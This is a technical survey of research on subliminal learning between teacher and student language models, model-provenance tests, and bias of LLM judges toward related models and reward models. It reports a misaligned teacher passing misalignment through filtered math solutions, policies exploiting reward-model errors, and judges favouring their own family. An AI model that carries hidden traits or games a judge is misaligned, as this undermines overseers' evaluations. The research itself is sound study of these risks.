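Swapping teacher and student can change the result greatly, even when the two models have the same size and architecture. In on-policy distillation, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as to itself, but it acquired little from any of them. In the number-sequence experiments, a copy of Pythia-160M retrained on newer software strongly influenced the original and the other retrained copy, but neither influenced it much.

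To study the two roles separately, Tang and colleagues took 13 checkpoints from one training run and distilled from each into each. They describe the transfer from checkpoint t to checkpoint s as

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s + c\, e^{-|t-s|/L}.$$

The teacher factor a_t is how effectively checkpoint t passes on a preference, and the student factor b_s is how readily checkpoint s acquires one. The last term, with c and L fitted to the data, adds to the prediction for checkpoints that are close together in training. The product alone explained 85% to 97% of the variation in 13 such grids, and the full formula explained 95% to 98%. The full formula also explained 90% to 97% of the variation in combinations left out of the fit. It fitted three of four OLMo runs about as well, but in the fourth it explained only 70% of the variation in the combinations left out.

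The ability to influence a student develops earlier in pretraining than the ability to learn from a teacher. In on-policy distillation, teachers made from a very early checkpoint, at 2,000 steps, could influence students from later checkpoints. Teachers from later checkpoints had stronger preferences but passed on almost none of them to a student at 2,000 steps. This happened in all 33 grids.

Suppose model A has a teacher factor of 0.8 and a student factor of 0.2, and model B has 0.3 and 0.5. Ignoring the last term, the transfer from A to B is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and from B to A it is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A symmetric score has the same value in both directions, so it can't be used to predict which direction works better. CKA, CAPA, error consistency, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the distance between log-likelihood vectors are all symmetric. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao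 and Zhong, 2026) notes the same limitation for traits within one base model. Its symmetric measure compares how two traits change the numbers a teacher writes, so it cannot explain why one trait promotes another more than the reverse.

KL divergence and GRACE change when the two models swap roles, but no experiment seems to have tested whether they change in the right direction. A fixed score may not get the direction right throughout training, because the stronger direction for the two retrained copies of Pythia-160M reversed partway through the student's training. The models' roles also varied with the animal.

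A symmetric score could still help rank teachers for a single student. But if transfer were purely a teacher factor times a student factor, the best teacher would be the same for every student, and measuring the teachers alone would be enough. The study that introduced the rank-surprisal ratio found nearly this pattern, with the same teachers suiting almost all of its students. However, the formula comes from checkpoints of single training runs, and the part of transfer that depends on the particular pair may be larger for models with separate training histories.

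### An explanation through steering vectors

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the transfer works by the student learning a steering vector, a fixed list of values added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They measured how an instruction, such as one to love cats, shifts the teacher's activations on average. As the student trained on numbers the teacher had written, its activations shifted in a similar direction. Removing this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

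On this account, transfer between models fails because the vector's side effects on the numbers differ from model to model. Blank and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5 with its own vectors made it better at predicting the numbers it had written under the corresponding instructions. Steering OLMo 3 with its own vectors for the same traits made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, so training an OLMo student on those numbers should not push it toward the trait. This account fits the weak transfer that Tang and colleagues found between most pairs of different models, but not the occasional strong cases, such as a 61-point gain in one run between Pythia models with different starting weights and data orders.

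Tang and colleagues dispute two of the paper's other claims. The first is that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the update for each parameter separately. They got at least as much transfer with plain gradient descent, using a learning rate several hundred times larger. The second is that it occurs only in low-rank training, which updates a small set of added parameters. They also found transfer when training all of the model's parameters with plain gradient descent, although Adam failed at all eight learning rates they tried. The successful students became much worse at predicting ordinary text, with their loss rising by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token.

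Tang and colleagues also question how useful steering is as a predictor of transfer. Blank and colleagues found that preferences transferred better for animals whose vectors steered the model more strongly, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals. Tang and colleagues found a similar rank correlation, 0.80, across 102 teachers that preferred dogs, but it disappeared once they accounted for the strength of each teacher's preference, which is easier to measure. Because Blank and colleagues compared animals and Tang and colleagues compared teachers for a single animal, steering may still explain why some preferences transfer and others don't.

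The strength of the teacher's preference explained 74% of the variation in how students from the teacher's own base model ranked. For six other Pythia students, it explained 12% to 44%. Adding each teacher's influence on its own base model as a second predictor raised these figures by at most 3.4 percentage points, so a teacher's success with one student is little help in predicting its success with another.

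Researchers also haven't settled which feature of the numbers carries the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws with the same frequencies, which removes any pattern in their order. This kept 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across responses removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano.

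### Preferences and skills

In all of these experiments, the student only becomes more likely to name an animal, which is very different from learning to solve problems. A constant shift in activations can produce a preference, but a mathematical solution needs different behaviour at each step. Students may not even acquire the teacher's preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that students picked up the teacher's topic but not its attitude to it. When asked which animal it loves, the original model named a cat in 8% of its answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 39% for students of a cat-hating teacher. Zhao and Zhong found that training often strengthens another trait more than the teacher's own. For example, training on the output of a teacher that prefers emerald can raise the probability of "green"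 more than that of "emerald".

Of these experiments, a test with small image networks comes closest to showing the transfer of a skill. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher, a digit classifier, extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and trained a student to match only those outputs on random images. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits accurately, but only if it began with the teacher's starting weights or had first learned to behave like the teacher's untrained network. This shows that a shared starting point can help an ability transfer when the data contain no information about the task.

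Teachers normally provide data that do contain such information, and a shared origin then seems to matter much less. In the GRACE experiments, a small LLaMA student learned more mathematics from a Qwen model than from any LLaMA teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* varied pretraining and measured students' performance, but it changed the teacher's size and amount of training text rather than what the two models had in common. An experiment like Tang and colleagues' that measured accuracy in mathematics would answer the question more directly.

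Sharing a base model can also be a drawback, because the teacher may pass on unwanted traits along with the skill, even after careful filtering. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make models misaligned in other ways. They then had it solve school mathematics problems and removed every response with a wrong answer or any sign of misalignment. A GPT-4.1 student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers.

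### Detecting a shared origin

Developers don't always disclose which model they started from, but several tests can detect it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses the models' weights. Each layer contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary because the starting weights are drawn at random in the same way for every position. Unit 57 in one model therefore has no special connection to unit 57 in an unrelated model. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then uses Spearman's rank correlation to measure whether paired units have similar positions. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so the test gives exact p-values.

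The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with Llama 2's architecture. One of these models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on 750 billion more tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2 70B.

Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this test by reordering the units. A second test starts by working out which units correspond, and it can also compare models with different architectures. It gives no exact p-values, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues used it to trace the layers of Llama 3.2 3B to particular layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

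Both tests check only whether two models had independent starting weights. Models that did count as independent even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's text. A fine-tuned copy and a model that merely began from the same random weights would both count as related. Preferences transferred very differently in these two cases, so a positive result shows less about compatibility than about ownership.

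Other tests work without the suspect model's weights. *Stemma* (2026) needs only the suspect model's text replies and the next-token scores of the suspected source. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) allows for several ancestors and returns a set of models that includes all of them at a chosen confidence level. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that models memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones. If a model's behaviour or text correlates with the order in which another model saw its training data, the two are unlikely to be independent.

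An outsider often lacks the source model's next-token scores or the order of its training data. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 almost always chose the same wrong answers, but using *Stemma* to confirm that they share an origin would require next-token scores from one of them.

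## Studies of judges that score models like themselves

A judge may give a related model a high score because the model is good, because the judge makes the same mistakes and marks them correct, or because the style is familiar. The score alone does not show which reason applies. A judge may also guess on questions it can't answer, and some of those guesses will favour the related model.

Researchers separate these explanations by holding something constant. When answers can be checked, they can look only at cases where the related model was wrong. They can show the same answer to several judges, so that answer quality can't explain differences between the judges' scores. Or they can train two students in the same way on text from different models, so that only the training text can explain why a judge treats them differently.

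### A judge's own wrong answers

In the simplest case, a judge compares its own answer with another model's. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were correct. When only one of two mathematics solutions was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was correct 97% of the time. But when its own solution was the wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred it 86% of the time.

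The second figure looks like favouritism, but a model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at judging solutions to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior answer from another model. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, authorship can't be the reason. These are some of their results:

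| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

(The Qwen figure is lower than Chen and colleagues' probably because it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts.)

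With the new control, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was strongest among larger models and the Qwen2.5 family, though the Qwen result in the table comes from only 20 problems. Chen and colleagues had found that judges favour their own mistakes less if they reason at length before giving a verdict. Under the new control, reasoning reduced the bias of some judges but increased it in several Qwen models.

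A judge without self-preference can still be a bad judge. Llama 3.1 8B didn't favour its own wrong solutions, but it gave other models' wrong solutions a probability of about 38% when the alternative was correct. For a developer who needs a judge, that probability matters more than whose mistakes the judge accepts.

### Similar models and shared mistakes

Some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking to avoid self-preference, but the ranking is still biased if the judge also favours models that resemble it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The researchers used the chosen options to compute CAPA, which measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. The judges marked the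 free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

The correlation between a judge's marks and its CAPA with the models it marked averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. It did so even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Accuracy explains some of this correlation, because accurate models should get high marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity therefore accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy doesn't explain. The effect was generally larger for small judges.

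These correlations don't show whether the judges respond to style or share the models' mistakes. A case study by Kim and colleagues shows what shared mistakes can do without any help from style. They used one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key and marked every other model by it. A model's marked accuracy is then its rate of agreement with the judge, and the error in the mark is

$$\text{marked} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong}).$$

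Suppose the judge is 80% accurate, and two models that are both wrong choose the same option 60% of the time, as on the Helm leaderboard. A weak model with 60% accuracy might be right on 5% of questions where the judge is wrong, and wrong together with the judge on 15%. The judge wrongly accepts 0.6 × 15% = 9% of its answers and wrongly rejects 5%, so the model scores 60 + 9 − 5 = 64%. A strong model with 90% accuracy might be right on 14% of questions where the judge is wrong, and wrong together with the judge on only 6%. It scores 90 + 3.6 − 14 = 79.6%. The measured gap between the models is then 15.6 points, although the true gap is 30.

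Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones. At the extreme, an exact copy of the judge would score 100%, while a perfect model's score would only equal the judge's own accuracy. A judge that reads a full solution can do better, because it may recognise a good argument for an answer it wouldn't have given. But the MMLU-Pro judges also could rely only on their own knowledge, so shared mistakes could explain much of their preference for similar models. Kim and colleagues recommend using a sample of known answers to correct the marks for each pair of judge and model.

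### Students trained on the judge's text

To isolate style, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of one base model on each set of answers, then had the three source models judge the students against each other on new prompts. Let W(i, j) be the win rate of student i, which learned from model i, when model j is the judge. The student's average under the two judges is

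$$A(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[W(i,i) + W(i,j)\big],$$

and the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right].$$

If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, each student's average win rate is 50% and the score is 20%. For evenly matched students, the score equals the percentage-point change in win rate between the two judges. The same change gives a higher score when the students are unequal. A 10-point change gives a score of 10% if they are evenly matched, but 16% if one of them wins 80% of comparisons on average.

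The researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text. These scores are for students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the original sources or judges:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's text, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
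| The writer had learned from the judge's text, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Different series of one family, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The bias passed through an intermediate model with little loss, but it was much weaker between separately trained models of one family. Part of that last drop may be because the judges in that row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker, and noisier verdicts also lower the score.

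Some pairs had no measurable leakage. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as the two teachers, the score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. Every high score involved Gemini. But a score near zero doesn't show that either judge is fair, because two judges with the same preferences would also produce it.

The judges favoured their own students without reliably recognising them. When asked whether a response came from their own student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The students' responses did have identifiable differences, since a small trained classifier could tell which of three students had written a response 82% of the time. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the responses to neutralise their style while keeping their meaning. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The rewriting may also have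 changed the responses' quality, but the drop supports the idea that judges respond to style.

Most of the effect depends on the student learning from the related model's text. When GPT-4o and Gemini only chose the better of two responses for DPO training, the score was 5.2% instead of 23.6%. A judge that supplies preference labels therefore passes on some of its own preferences, but much less than a teacher does. A teacher is a poor judge of its own student because its scores will partly reflect how well the student has copied its style.

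### Families of models

More often, the judge and candidate are different models from the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Judges Matters*, using two model sizes from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Judges from every family compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair of responses shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge scored its own responses.

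The average support that judge family j gives candidate family c is

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where b_c is the candidate's general strength and γ_jc is any extra support from this judge. The obvious test compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. That difference includes b_c, so a judge from a strong family looks biased even if γ is zero. Awuni and colleagues instead compare judges on the same candidate, which cancels b_c.

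| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Corrected difference (points) | Uncorrected difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

On the uncorrected measure, Qwen's judge seems by far the most biased and Yi's seems unbiased, mainly because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The corrected bias averages 6.7 points. This average hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for response length, similarity of meaning and the candidates' strength, or when they adjusted for two human annotators' verdicts on a smaller set.

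*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) had suggested that judges overrate any text they can easily predict, whether or not they wrote it. To test this across families, Awuni and colleagues recorded the average log probability per token that each judge gave to the first 400 characters of each response. The average was −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, which means that judges gave tokens from their own family about twice the probability on average. Adding this measurement to a regression cut the family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the regression's scale.

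This average log probability, with its sign reversed, is the same quantity as a student's loss on a teacher's text. That loss was only a mediocre guide to choosing a teacher, but here it predicts a bias. Computing it takes one pass over each response. This result doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, since some text may be both easier to predict and better. Awuni and colleagues note that a stronger test would vary how predictable a response is while keeping its quality the same.

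The judges were also very sensitive to order. Swapping the two responses changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons overall and in 78.8% of Gemma's. Random errors can't explain rates above 50%, because if a judge picks the response it prefers with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Gemma must often have been choosing the first response whatever it contained. The researchers counted reversed verdicts as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those comparisons, so 6.7 points may be an underestimate.

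### Current models on medical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used the same idea with eight newer models and 620 questions from practising doctors. Every model answered every question, and every model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without knowing who wrote them. If r_kj is the rank that judge k gives to model j's answer, the bias of judge j on one question is

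$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \ne j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}.$$

A positive value means the judge ranked its own answer closer to first place than the other seven judges did. All eight judges had a positive average. The average ranks below are calculated from the bias values in the paper and from how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Model | Average rank from its own judge | Average rank from the other judges | Bias (positions) |
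|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The average bias was 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. Individual judges' biases are hard to compare, because a model that others already rank highly cannot rise much further. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97, for example, is almost the largest it could have had.

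Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the questions used for this test, so hiding the names does little to prevent it. Giving the judges no scoring criteria left the bias about the same, at 1.26. Judges also ranked the answers of both models in their family 1.27 positions higher than judges from outside the family did, but this average includes their own answers, so it doesn't show how much they favoured the other model.

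Showing every judge the same answer controls for differences between answers but not for differences in the judges' ability. A judge might rank its own answer highly because it alone identifies a correct point. That could explain one positive result, but it is unlikely to explain eight, including those of the two Qwen models with the weakest answers. The doctors' review in Ansari and colleagues' study is incomplete, so we don't yet know which rankings were closer to the clinical truth.

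### Taking a judge from another provider

A judge from another provider avoids self-preference and family preference, as long as the candidate wasn't trained on text from that judge. It is much less effective at preventing shared mistakes, because frontier judges from different companies tend to make the same errors. Frontier judges share few errors with open-weight judges, though.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* converts the correlation between errors into an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict is about as variable as that of

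$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so three judges from three companies provided as much independent evidence as 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. These are the results for several panels on the same 400 comparisons from RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
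|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight judges | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the weaker judges to the six frontier models doubled the effective number and slightly improved the majority vote, but the three most accurate judges alone still did better. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier judges averaged only 68%, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok. Adding judges with independent errors therefore seems to help when the strong judges aren't much more accurate than the weak ones.

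Changing the judge's design doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no reasoning, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, while the expected share was 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Each company's more expensive model repeated those errors too.

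Some of these may reflect a reading of the rating scale that the judges shared and the human raters didn't, rather than a failure to recognise quality. On most of the scales, Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than the human raters, and Rao and Callison-Burch point out that rating conventions missing from the instructions could explain this. Either way, a second judge from another company would have agreed with the first, and only the human labels revealed that the judges and the raters disagreed.

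### Judges as a source of reward

A judge that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning has to do more than rank responses correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that it also has to give clearly different rewards to the responses that the policy actually writes. They measure this by the reward variance,

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

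where r̄(x) is the policy's average reward on prompt x. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by 100, so researchers have to put judges on a common scale before comparing them.

Low reward variance slows learning because each response changes the policy in proportion to how far its reward is from the average. In the simplest case, where every response has its own adjustable score and there is no KL penalty, the score of response y changes at the rate π(y|x)(r(x, y) − r̄(x)). If all the likely responses get nearly the same reward, r(x, y) − r̄(x) is close to zero for them and π(y|x) is close to zero for the rest, so every score changes slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so lowering the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

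An accurate judge can still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. If a judge gives three responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order, it is perfectly accurate, but a model trained on those scores learns almost nothing if other responses are rare.

A judge can also work well for one policy and poorly for another. Suppose responses B and C are equally good and all others are poor. Judge 1 gives a reward of 1 to B and 0 to everything else, and judge 2 does the same for C. One policy writes B 20% of the time and C 0.1% of the time, and another policy does the reverse. Judge 1's reward variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first policy but only about 0.001 for the second, so it can train the first quickly and the second hardly at all. Judge 2 can train only the second quickly. No ranking of judges that ignores the policy can therefore be right for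 both. On-policy distillation has a similar obstacle, since a student can't learn a token that it almost never writes.

In experiments with a Pythia policy of 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers used a separate, high-quality reward model to stand in for human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but had low variance. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the sixth model, which the researchers designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, and six reward models are a small sample for any correlation.

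At first, training directly on the stand-in for human preferences was slower than training on some of the less accurate reward models. With longer training, those models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward could fall as the policy learned to exploit their errors. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. High variance alone wasn't enough. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward much.

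*RewardBench 2* (2025) includes tests with a larger policy. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. Tulu 3 8B was then trained by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, all of which had the policy's tokenizer. Benchmark scores helped to identify the weakest reward models, but those with scores from about 50 to 68 all led to similar results if they came from the policy's own line of development. The top-scoring reward models that came from a different line often failed to improve the policy. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning also did worse.

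A close relationship between judge and policy may therefore help in training even though it biases an audit. Sharing a base model was not enough, since the reward models that failed came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base as Tulu 3 8B and differs only in later training. Low reward variance on Tulu's responses may explain the failure. One could check for low variance before training by sampling several responses per prompt and scoring them with each candidate judge.
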